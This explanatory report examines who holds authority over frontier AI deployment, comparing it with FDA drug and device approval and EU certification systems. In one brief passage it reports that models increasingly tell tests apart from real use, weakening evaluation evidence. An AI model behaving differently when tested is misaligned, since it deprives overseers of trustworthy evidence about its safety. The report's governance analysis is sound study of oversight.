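# Who should hold authority over the decision to deploy a frontier AI model

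## What is decided when a frontier model is deployed, and what forms can authority take?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, answer medical questions and translate a contract, whereas older AI systems did one job each. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the best-known frontier models. These companies train a model on enormous quantities of data, test it, and then deploy it, which means letting people use it. People at the company usually make the decision to deploy. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a present split in which companies build models and decide whether to deploy them, independent evaluators can examine models and give warnings but cannot stop a deployment, and governments can regulate only inside their own borders.

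Lawmakers need a more precise definition than "near the highest capability". California's *SB 53* (2025), a transparency law for AI developers, defines a frontier model as a broad, adaptable model trained using more than 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) computing operations. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies and civil society groups together, relies more on ability. Under this guidance, a model may count as frontier if, for instance, it significantly advances the state of the art or can take actions in the world directly. California's approach has the advantage that a developer can estimate operations before training starts. But the number of operations is only an indirect measure of danger, and the model's abilities become apparent later, in testing. California's legislators evidently expect the threshold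 to become outdated, since they told the state's Department of Technology to reassess the definition every year from 2027.

### Why outsiders have a stake

A frontier model can hurt people who never bought or used it. The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic finished in early 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Whoever has the model could therefore attack anyone who runs that software. Legislators are worried about large-scale harm, and SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

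*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from over 30 countries, notes that developers bear only some of the potential harm from the risks they create. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore leave out part of everyone else's losses. The evidence about those risks is also rarely conclusive. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

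Holding a model back also has drawbacks. The same skill that lets a model break into a browser can help the browser's maker patch it. Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that when Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026, its cybersecurity customers were among those frustrated.

### A launch is several decisions

Deployment means making a model available for use, whether to the developer's own staff, selected customers or the public. California's SB 53 defines it more narrowly. Under that law, a developer "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, and separate duties cover staff use. The broader definition is more useful because employees are nearly always the first to use a frontier model, and letting them use it is already a decision by the company.

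Mythos Preview was deployed in stages, starting with *internal deployment*, the use of a model inside the company that built it. Anthropic's staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might misbehave and damage the company's own systems. It was the first such review Anthropic had held before widespread internal use. The caution makes sense because models inside a company often run with fewer safeguards than customers' versions and with wider permissions, such as write access to experimental code or the ability to start training runs (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). Companies also use these models to build the next ones. Outsiders see very little of internal use because it produces no customer complaints or press reviews. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that far less is known about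 how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on external release.

*Limited preview* is release to a chosen group of outside users. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it had offered Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only, and that it would not offer the model generally. Management chose this restraint even though, as the company noted, its safety framework (its policy on testing for and responding to severe risks) did not require it.

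The next step was *general release*, which opens a model to the public. Goldman (2026) reported that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first publicly available model of the Mythos class, on 9 June after becoming confident in new guardrails. *Major updates* follow, and by November Anthropic had reached version 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. It is hard to say whether each update needs a new decision, particularly for internal models, which developers can change continuously without announcing a version.

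Some developers also take the separate step of *releasing the weights*, the numbers inside a model that turn an input into an output. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines and strip out its safeguards. Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI have released models this way.

A developer can largely undo the deployment of a model that runs on its own servers. Three days after the release of Fable 5, the White House directed that no foreign national should use it or its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off every user of both. The company later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval, according to the announcements on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. A developer can also reverse a bad update if it has kept the old version. Nobody can reverse what happened while the model was running, such as a break-in at a hospital or research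 that an internal model did towards its successor.

Bengio and colleagues state that a developer cannot recall model weights once they are released. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but a motivated person needs only one saved copy. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible step like this exists only if someone can prevent it. They also warn against watching only the launch meeting, because a release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, and earlier ones (which tests to run, which incidents to class as minor) may already have settled it.

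### Who does what in a decision

A person or body can stand in six different relations to a launch:

- To **propose** is to put the launch forward in the first place.
- To **recommend** is to tell the decider formally which option to take.
- To **decide** is to choose, with effect, whether and when the launch happens.
- To **veto** is to stop a launch that others with decision power want to make.
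- To be **consulted** is to give information or an opinion beforehand, which the decider may ignore.
- To be **notified** is to learn of the decision.

Management consultants have used similar lists for years. Bain & Company's scheme, for example, separates people who give input but have no veto from people who must "agree" before a decision can proceed, such as executives responsible for legal compliance. It gives the final decision to one person so that one person is accountable for it. There is an older argument for dividing these roles. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, found that organisations whose decision-makers do not bear the main financial risk of their decisions separate starting and carrying out a decision from ratifying and monitoring it. On this argument, the people who want a project should not also be the ones who approve it. The argument applies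 with some force to frontier models if outsiders bear much of the risk.

A hypothetical launch shows how much a safety committee's role matters. A company plans to release a model on Thursday. On Monday, its five-person safety committee finds that a simple trick defeats the safeguards against cyberattacks in one of every twenty attempts, and it wants three weeks to fix this. The head of product wants to keep the Thursday date because a rival launches the week after, and the chief executive agrees.

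A committee's power over a launch planned for Thursday depends on the form of its authority. If it only has a right to notification, it gets an email on Wednesday with the launch time. If the chief executive must consult it, the committee writes a memo, and the chief executive reads it but can still launch on Thursday. The chief executive can also launch against the committee's formal recommendation, but doing so leaves a record, which will make some chief executives hesitate. If the committee has a veto, the chief executive cannot launch until it signs off, but can argue, fund a faster fix, or try to replace its members. If the committee itself decides, it sets the launch date and may keep Thursday.

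The five people and their finding are the same in every case. The holder of a veto can block a model's release but cannot order one, so a committee with only a veto does not set the release schedule.

### Authority from outside the company

Governments and independent bodies can hold versions of the same roles. Five forms of authority are common across industries. The quickest way to tell them apart is by their default rule, which determines what happens to the launch if the authority does not respond.

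| Form | What it means | Default if the authority is silent | Who must produce the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | No launch until the authority says yes | No launch | The producer, to the authority's satisfaction |
| Notice with a waiting period | Launch after a fixed time unless the authority objects | Launch when the time runs out | The producer files; the authority must find grounds to object |
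| Self-certification | The producer formally states that the product meets the rules, then launches | Launch once the producer has signed | The producer, mostly for its own files |
| Notice only | The producer informs the authority, which cannot delay the launch | Launch on the producer's date | The producer, as far as the rules ask |
| Recall power | The authority can restrict or withdraw a product already in use | The product stays available | Usually the authority, which must show a problem |

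Prior approval of frontier models exists mainly as a proposal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "release gate" in which companies would first share their own safety tests and independent bodies would later run tests too. Regulators could eventually use that evidence to decide whether to authorise a potentially high-risk model. If the results fell short, the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

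SB 53 is an example of a notice-only rule. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model "before, or concurrently with" deploying it, and large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. A company can lawfully publish the report when it launches the model, which leaves outsiders no time to act on it before deployment.

The order in the table is rough. Self-certification ranks above notice because the producer must claim that the product meets a standard, and can be wrong. But an authority might well learn more from a detailed notice than from a one-page certificate. Recall power comes last because the public is already exposed by the time an authority uses it. Its effectiveness depends heavily on the stage: it can work within days on a model that runs on the developer's own servers, as in June 2026, but does very little once the weights are published.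 An authority can also hold recall power alongside any of the other four.

Default rules matter most when an authority is slow. If an office receives thirty models a year but can examine only ten, a prior approval rule delays the other twenty, to the detriment of their developers and would-be users, while a waiting period lets those twenty be deployed unexamined, which puts the public at risk. A legislature choosing between these two forms is therefore also choosing who bears the harm when the office has too few staff.

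### Formal and practical authority

Formal authority is holding a role on paper, while practical authority is control over what actually happens. Someone can have one without the other. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) give the standard treatment in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, where they call practical authority "real authority."

Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who works for her and suggests projects. Think of a board and a launch team. Each can spend effort on finding out what the options are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. If the principal knows the facts, she picks her favourite option, worth B to her. If only the agent knows them, he recommends his own favourite, worth b to him, and she accepts it, because on average it still gives her a fraction α of B. If neither knows,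 nothing happens. The costs of effort are g_P for her and g_A for him, and β is the fraction of b that he gets when she picks. Their payoffs are then:

u_P = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g_P(E)

u_A = E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b − g_A(e)

If the board informs itself about a launch with probability E, and the team is informed with probability e, the team gets its way with probability (1 − E)·e. Suppose the board informs itself about one launch in five (E = 0.2) and the team is informed about nine in ten (e = 0.9). The team then makes the choice in 72% of cases and the board in 20%, although the board has formal authority over all of them. Closer supervision, however, weakens the team's incentive to investigate. An extra unit of effort earns the team (1 − E)·b, where b is its benefit from getting its way, and this return falls as the board investigates more often.

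The uninformed principal approves the agent's preferred option because it is, on average, good for her. That assumption fits frontier models badly, because it may not hold if a launch could do catastrophic harm. A board that does not know the facts may then do better to refuse. Requiring prior approval makes refusal the default.

Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority downwards. They mention company directors who don't get involved until the annual report arrives, when they can usually only rubber-stamp it. Even with a veto, the invented safety committee would probably sign off too if 400 pages of test results reached it at six on Wednesday evening and its analysts were on loan from the product department.

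Authority can therefore depend on who controls the information, the timetable and the budget. Kwon and Casper give the example of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill before the US Congress. It would let regulators demand a company's code, data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to look at, and they would see no sign of a model that was never released outside the company. Control of the timetable can also give influence to a body with no formal veto. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its new model, Sol. Fortune (2026) counted this as the second time in a month that a leading developer's best model stayed out of general release.

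Rosenbacke and colleagues want outside reviewers whom the company neither pays nor directs, and internal critics whose salary and promotion do not depend on the launch. They regard a power to stop a launch as only a claim until someone has used or tested it. The number of launches stopped would still be a poor measure, because a committee that everyone expects to say no may rarely have to. The figure Rosenbacke and colleagues most want companies to publish is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them.

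## Who decides that a new drug may be sold?

In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug. Under a 1938 law, a company only had to notify the FDA and wait 60 days. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding its application incomplete, which restarted the waiting period. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in countries that had allowed it, and in 1962 Congress began to require FDA approval before sale and proof that a drug works. According to a 1973 Supreme Court opinion, the FDA must refuse a drug that lacks "substantial evidence" of effectiveness.

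### One drug's path to market

Before testing a new heart failure pill in people, a company must send the FDA an investigational application with its animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the first trial. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application goes into effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". Human trials can therefore start if the FDA doesn't object during the waiting period, whereas sale requires its approval. In its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the FDA acknowledged that this process "gives reviewers little time" to decide. The lighter rule is easier to defend for a trial than for sale, because a first trial usually involves a few dozen volunteers under close observation, an ethics committee must also approve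 it, and the FDA can halt it later.

After several trials over some years, the company files its marketing application. The U.S. Code section *New drugs* lists the grounds on which the FDA must refuse it. The main grounds are that the tests do not show the drug to be safe, the manufacturing methods cannot keep its quality constant, the label is misleading, or substantial evidence of effectiveness is missing. "Substantial evidence" means adequate and well-controlled studies, so the company carries the burden of proof. The company can ask for a hearing if the FDA refuses, but more often it receives a letter listing the deficiencies, fixes them and applies again.

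Since 1992, companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviewers, and in return the agency aims to decide on most applications by a target date. For a pill with a new active ingredient, the goal is ten months, or six if the pill would be a significant improvement on existing treatment. The count starts after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so a decision under the ten-month goal is due about a year after the application arrives. If the FDA misses the date, the company still cannot sell the pill until the agency approves it.

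For a difficult application, the FDA may convene an advisory committee of outside experts, who hear the evidence in public and vote. The agency generally follows the vote but does not have to (*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, staff report of the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, 2022). Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) compared committee recommendations with FDA actions from 2008 to 2015 and found that they disagreed in 22% of cases. The FDA was stricter than its advisers in about three quarters of those cases.

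The FDA's own physicians, statisticians and chemists write reviews and recommend a decision. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the director of an office inside the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research normally signs the decision. Several people can overrule that director, including the head of the centre and the FDA commissioner, a political appointee. The statute gives the power of approval to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who delegates it to the commissioner and can take it back. Secretary Kathleen Sebelius did so in 2011, when Commissioner Margaret Hamburg was ready to let girls of any age buy the emergency contraceptive Plan B One-Step without a prescription and Sebelius ordered her to refuse. Two years later a federal judge found that Sebelius had acted for political reasons and ordered the FDA to lift the restriction.

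### Two contested approvals

Both of the disputes below ended in *accelerated approval*. This route lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as the level of a protein, if that effect is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit.

Eteplirsen, from Sarepta Therapeutics, treats some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal genetic disease in which the muscles lack a protein called dystrophin. Its main trial had twelve patients. The FDA's *Summary Review* (2016) records the agency's internal dispute over the drug. In April 2016 the advisory committee voted 7–6 against accelerated approval. Sarepta then sent muscle samples from another small study, which showed an average gain in dystrophin of about 0.3% of the normal level. Ellis Unger, the office director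 responsible for the drug, thought this was far too little to help anyone. He put the useful level at 10% of normal or more, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*. The review team and Unger's immediate superior agreed with him, but Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, did not.

Woodcock told the advisory committee that reviewers work hard to avoid approving a drug that fails but think much less about rejecting one that works, which also harms patients. She also thought accelerated approval should not be limited to "sure bet" drugs. Unger replied that no reliable data linked such a small increase to any benefit, and that approval would suggest that political pressure guides FDA decisions. Woodcock's general point about the two kinds of error is strong, but it does not show that this drug works. She also argued that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" to continue its research,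 which is hard to reconcile with a law that makes approval depend on evidence about the drug.

Unger appealed. An internal board could examine only whether the centre had given him a fair hearing, and found that it had. It also noted that nobody at any level would have formally reviewed his scientific objections, and urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to review them himself or convene experts. Califf instead chose to "defer to Dr. Woodcock's judgment and authority", as Lincoln Daily News reported. He later explained that he didn't think a political appointee should be "delving into individual product decisions", according to BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016). Woodcock therefore prevailed over her reviewers, the office director and the advisory committee. Califf's restraint protects reviewers from politicians, but in this case it left the final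 decision to one of the two parties to the dispute.

Billy Dunn, the head of the FDA's Office of Neuroscience, who signed the approval of Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, favoured it from early on. Biogen had stopped both of its large trials in March 2019 because an independent analysis predicted failure. Further analysis suggested that one had succeeded after all, and Dunn thought it might be "a home run". The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the following year. The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. FDA statisticians, who considered the evidence insufficient, received the draft two or three days before their comments were due. Despite the joint document, none of the advisory committee's eleven members backed approval.

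On 7 April 2021 an internal council of FDA experts also responded unfavourably. Within three weeks the agency had switched to the accelerated route, reasoning that the drug clears amyloid plaque from the brain. Dunn had told the advisory committee in November that the FDA was not using amyloid in this way, and the agency did not consult the committee or the council about this new basis for approval. The head of the drug centre, Patrizia Cavazzoni, and several other senior officials supported approval, while the head of biostatistics dissented. Dunn signed the approval letter on 7 June, and three members of the advisory committee resigned in protest. The FDA told ABC News that it had based the decision on its scientific evaluation of the data.

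The advisory committee and the statisticians had only a right to be consulted, and the FDA overruled them. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, did the most to stop aducanumab, which Biogen had priced at $56,000 a year. In April 2022 Medicare limited coverage to patients in approved studies, "effectively dooming the drug's commercial prospects", according to Axios' *Congressional probe faults FDA on Biogen Alzheimer's drug approval* (2022). A drug company needs buyers as well as permission to sell, so a large insurer can effectively block a drug that the regulator has approved.

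### Politics and speed since 2025

In 2025 political appointees became more closely involved in individual reviews. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products and had supported aducanumab's approval, resigned that March after the health department told him to leave or be dismissed. In June Commissioner Marty Makary announced a voucher scheme intended to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two for drugs that served "national priorities", such as affordability. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that reviewers made recommendations, a special council discussed them with the agency's leaders, and the relevant centre kept the final decision. The legal standard of evidence did not change. By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs.

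Some suspected that the scheme favoured companies that had met President Trump's demands, for instance by lowering prices. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. A reviewer with two months instead of ten has the same formal role but much less time to find reasons to reject a drug.

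Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the scheme, but the health department denies this. The FDA still has no commissioner. Trump chose a White House aide, Heidi Overton, in August, but *White House withdraws nominee for FDA commissioner* (Lupkin, 2026) reports that the administration withdrew her nomination before an expected Senate committee vote. *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton* (Gardner, 2026) reports that analysts expect little disruption, which is plausible because career staff sign most approvals. The shortage of career staff may matter more. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency is still recovering from a mass departure in 2025.

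### An opinion and a decision in the EU

The European Union gives the scientific judgement and the legal decision to separate bodies. For most new types of drug, a company applies to the European Medicines Agency, whose scientific committee is made up of members nominated by the EU countries. Under the EU's 2004 regulation, the committee must give an opinion within 210 days, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. The company can ask the committee to re-examine a negative opinion. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then makes the binding decision after consulting representatives of the member states.

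The Commission nearly always follows the committee. If it departs from the opinion, it must attach a detailed explanation. It can also send an opinion back. In early 2025 it asked the committee whether new safety information changed its support for lecanemab, another Alzheimer's drug. The committee said it did not, and the Commission approved the drug that April.

The European committee recommended against eteplirsen in 2018 and against aducanumab in 2021. Neither opinion proves that the Americans were wrong, since the two systems can weigh the same uncertainty differently. But the committee evidently shared the doubts of Unger and the FDA's statisticians.

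### Who releases each batch

Even after a drug is approved for sale, someone must decide whether each batch may leave the factory. EU law gives this decision to a named individual inside the company, the *Qualified Person*. Directive 2001/83/EC requires every drug manufacturer to have at least one, with a degree in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry or a related subject and practical experience of testing medicines. The Qualified Person certifies in a register that each batch complies with the law and the terms of the drug's approval. No batch may leave the factory without that certification, and a chief executive who lacks the qualifications cannot sign instead.

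The Qualified Person is less independent than this power suggests. The company hires and pays the Qualified Person, and the directive contains no protection against dismissal. Personal liability partly makes up for this. Member states must enforce the Qualified Person's duties and may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin, and national law can add criminal penalties. Someone who could lose a career over a bad signature has a strong reason to refuse to sign. The company also has a reason not to retaliate, since if it fires its only Qualified Person, it cannot ship anything until it finds another.

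The American equivalent is a department called the *quality control unit*, which FDA manufacturing rules require each company to have. The unit has the authority to approve or reject every batch, as well as the ingredients, packaging and labels. The company chooses its members, who need no licence. The FDA expects the unit to be independent of production, though the rule does not specify to whom it must report.

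The quality unit's staff face no special liability, but American law can punish the executives above them. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain, over rodents in a food warehouse. Prosecutors had to show only that Park had the authority to prevent or correct the violation, not that he intended it. His fine was $250, though the same law allows prison sentences. The principle also covers drugs, so a chief executive who overrules the quality unit risks personal prosecution.

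The Qualified Person and the quality unit are effective partly because they each decide a narrow question, whether a batch meets a specification that regulators have already accepted. Neither can reopen the question of whether the drug should be on the market. AI developers have no comparably settled specification for a model.

### Changes after approval

After a drug is approved, companies continue to move production to new factories, alter formulas and rewrite labels. Part 314 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) sorts these changes by how much they could harm the drug's quality, safety or effectiveness.

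| Route | Potential for harm | Example | When the company may ship the changed drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Substantial | A new formula | After the FDA approves the change |
| 30-day notice | Moderate | A different container that does not affect quality | 30 days after the FDA receives the notice, unless it objects |
| Immediate notice | Moderate, for listed changes | A stronger safety warning on the label | As soon as the FDA receives the notice |
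| Annual report | Minimal | An editorial correction to the label | At once, with a report to the FDA later |

A single drug can therefore fall under several forms of authority at once. The company first decides which route a change takes, and the FDA can correct that decision. If the company files a 30-day notice and the FDA replies that the change needs prior approval, the company must wait for that approval. New safety warnings take the immediate route because patients could come to harm while the FDA considered the wording.

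The scheme depends on regulators being able to predict a change's effects from its type. Decades of manufacturing experience make that possible for a new bottle or tablet coating. When regulators cannot predict the effects, they have good reason to ask for evidence first.

### Deadlines and the cost of delay

The FDA's time goals do not change the default, but they seem to affect when officials approve drugs. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared new drug approvals before and after the goals came in and found that approvals had begun to bunch in the weeks just before the target dates. They then compared how drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline and drugs approved at other times fared once patients were taking them.

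Drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American label. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, which is compatible with anything from a small increase to a very large one.

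FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that they could not reproduce the result from the agency's own records. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found the bunching and a higher rate of safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. There is good evidence that deadlines change the timing of decisions, but it is harder to show that haste caused the safety problems, because the drugs still under review in the final weeks may already have been the difficult cases.

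Slower review would also harm patients. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to new drugs under the same 1992 fee law had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. As an extreme upper limit, they put the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons at about 56,000 years. These figures depend heavily on how the economists converted the value of drugs into years of life, but the gap between them is wide enough to allow for some error.

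The right level of caution in approving drugs also depends on the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how much risk of approving a useless drug a regulator should accept to minimise the total harm from wrong approvals and wrong rejections. The conventional limit is 2.5%. They arrived at 24–28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

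## Who decides that a medical device may be sold?

In the United States, a medical device's risk determines whether its maker or the FDA decides if it may be sold. Devices range from elastic bandages to pacemakers, and under a 1976 law the FDA sorts them into three classes. Class I devices need only *general controls*, such as registration and rules on manufacturing and labelling. Class II devices also need *special controls*, such as a performance standard or a patient registry. Class III covers devices, often life-supporting ones, for which the FDA lacks the information to say that general and special controls would be enough.

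Makers of most class I devices and some class II devices can start selling without any review. The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* gives an elastic bandage as an example. Other devices need a decision from the agency through one of three routes.

| Route | Typical device | What the maker must show | When it may sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Elastic bandage | That it follows the general rules | When it chooses |
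| 510(k) notification | Knee implant, glucose meter | That the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market | After the FDA clears it |
| De Novo request | A new kind of device with low or moderate risk | That controls can make it reasonably safe and effective, although no earlier device is comparable | After the FDA grants the request |
| Premarket approval | Pacemaker | That the device is reasonably safe and effective, on its own evidence | After the FDA approves it |

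The 510(k), named after a section of the statute, is the most common of the three. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014) puts its share at about 98% of devices that need review, with the rest going through premarket approval or a variant of it for small groups of patients. A De Novo grant also helps competitors, because later makers can use the 510(k) by comparing their devices with the new one.

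A maker must file a 510(k) at least 90 days before it starts selling a device. The law calls this a notification, and it resembles the 60-day notice that drug companies gave under the 1938 law. But the same statute places every new device in class III, where it needs premarket approval, unless the FDA finds it substantially equivalent to an eligible earlier device. If the FDA has not answered after 90 days, the device is still in class III and, unlike under the 1938 law, the maker cannot sell it. A 510(k) is therefore a form of prior approval with an easier test to pass, although a successful result is customarily called "clearance" rather than "approval" (Rys 2022, *Premarket Notification 510(k) and De Novo Requests*). The filing is also much longer than a simple notice, now averaging over 1,000 pages according to the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*.

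### How the FDA compares a new device with an old one

The earlier device is called the *predicate*, and the maker chooses it. In *The 510(k) Program* (2014), its guide for companies and reviewers, the FDA sets out the comparison as a series of questions:

1. Is the predicate legally on the market, and free of the premarket approval requirement?
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use? If not, they are not equivalent.
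3. Do they have the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source? If so, they are equivalent and the comparison ends.
4. If the technology differs, does the difference raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If so, they are not equivalent.
5. If the questions are the same, are the maker's test methods acceptable, and do the results show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

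The guide applies these questions to a knee implant with a new coating. The maker picks a knee implant with a different coating as its predicate. Both replace a knee, so the intended use is the same, but the coatings differ chemically. The FDA asks what could go wrong with the new coating. It might irritate the body or weaken the implant's hold on the bone, and both concerns apply equally to the old coating. The new implant therefore raises no different questions, and the FDA's decision depends on the test results.

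A hip implant with the new coating is already on the market. The maker may use the same methods to test its own coating, but it cannot use the hip implant as its predicate, because the FDA does not let a maker take the intended use from one device and the technology from another.

A maker that fails only for lack of data can file again with more. If the device has no suitable predicate, has a new intended use, or uses technology that raises different questions, it needs premarket approval or, if its risk is low enough, a De Novo grant.

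The main weakness of this system is that predicates form chains. The FDA may have cleared a predicate by comparing it with an earlier device, and so on back to products already on sale in 1976. Each device can differ only slightly from its predicate while the newest differs greatly from the oldest. A device that its maker withdrew voluntarily can still serve as a predicate, but one that the FDA removed from the market cannot. The FDA can break a chain by moving a type of device into class III. It has eliminated 1,758 devices as predicates since 1976, 84% of them since 2012.

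### Recalls of cleared and approved devices

Zuckerman and colleagues examined the 113 most serious device recalls of 2005–2009, in which the device had a reasonable chance of causing death or serious harm. According to the review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* (2012), 80 of the 113 (71%) involved devices cleared through the 510(k), as one might expect if it let unsafe devices through. Another eight involved exempt devices. Thirteen of the 80 involved class III devices, which Congress had meant for premarket approval but which could use the easier 510(k) route until the FDA required a full application. Zuckerman and colleagues suggested that premarket approval might have exposed some of the risks sooner, although trials are often too small to reveal a rare malfunction.

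The 71% figure doesn't account for how many devices come through each route. Shapiro estimates that about 98% of reviewed devices come through the 510(k), so if the two routes were equally risky, cleared devices should account for nearly all the recalls, rather than 71% of them.

In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) followed 28,556 devices that the FDA had cleared or approved between 2008 and 2017. Of the devices later recalled, 97% had come through the 510(k) pathway. But compared with 510(k) devices, those with premarket approval had 2.7 times the *hazard* of recall, which is the rate of recall among devices not yet recalled, and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall.

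Pacemakers need premarket approval because they can kill when they fail, so one would expect more serious recalls among approved devices even if the FDA examined them perfectly. These figures therefore do not show that premarket approval makes devices more dangerous, or that the 510(k) is strict enough. A fair test would compare similar devices that went through different routes, but few such pairs exist because the law assigns the route by risk.

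The FDA defends the 510(k) pathway by saying that less than 2% of cleared devices have a moderate or serious recall each year. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (2026) reports that of 48,376 devices cleared between 2008 and 2023, about 11% had at least one recall. The two figures are compatible because a small annual rate adds up over a device's life, but a patient with an implant has more reason to care about the longer-term figure.

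### Declaration and certification in the EU

In the European Union, the manufacturer declares that its device conforms to EU law and puts the CE mark on it. For most devices, no government office makes the decision that the FDA makes in the United States. The manufacturer can certify the simplest devices, such as non-sterile bandages, without outside approval. For a higher-risk device, it first needs a certificate from a *notified body*, usually a private company, that an EU member state has designated to assess devices.

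The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system (its procedures for designing, making and checking products). For the riskiest devices, it also examines the design. It can refuse a certificate, or suspend or withdraw one later. For some implants, it must also consult a panel of independent experts, but it can depart from their advice if it gives reasons.

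The state mostly supervises the inspectors. A national authority checks that a notified body has competent staff and is independent of its clients, monitors its work, and can withdraw its designation. National authorities can also order a dangerous device off the market. But the notified body that can block an ordinary high-risk device before launch is paid by the applicant. A strict notified body could lose clients to a lenient one, and the same problem would arise with private certifiers for AI.

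### The person responsible for regulatory compliance

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also gives duties to a named individual inside the manufacturer. Each manufacturer must have at least one *person responsible for regulatory compliance*. This person needs four years' experience in device regulation or quality management, or one year's experience and a degree in a field such as law, medicine, pharmacy or engineering. A small company may use an outsider if that person is permanently and continuously available to it.

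The responsible person must ensure that the company properly checks each device before release, keeps the technical file and declaration of conformity up to date, monitors devices in use, and reports serious incidents to the authorities. The regulation forbids the company from putting this person at a disadvantage for doing the job properly. EU drug law gives no such protection to the Qualified Person who releases drug batches.

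But the Qualified Person can block a batch by not signing, while the device regulation does not explicitly require the responsible person's signature. A chief executive who wants to ship a doubtful device could overrule that person's objection, at some legal risk to the company, so the role does more to protect someone who objects than to stop a launch.

### The PIP breast implants

The best-known failure of the European system involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, which approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In 2004, after the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also certified the design. By then PIP had been filling implants with an unapproved silicone gel for more than a year.

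TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment of 16 February 2017, TÜV Rheinland announced every visit beforehand and never inspected PIP's business records or ordered tests on the implants. French government inspectors discovered the gel in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. The French health ministry and several foreign authorities advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because they could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation. A French court later convicted PIP's managers of fraud.

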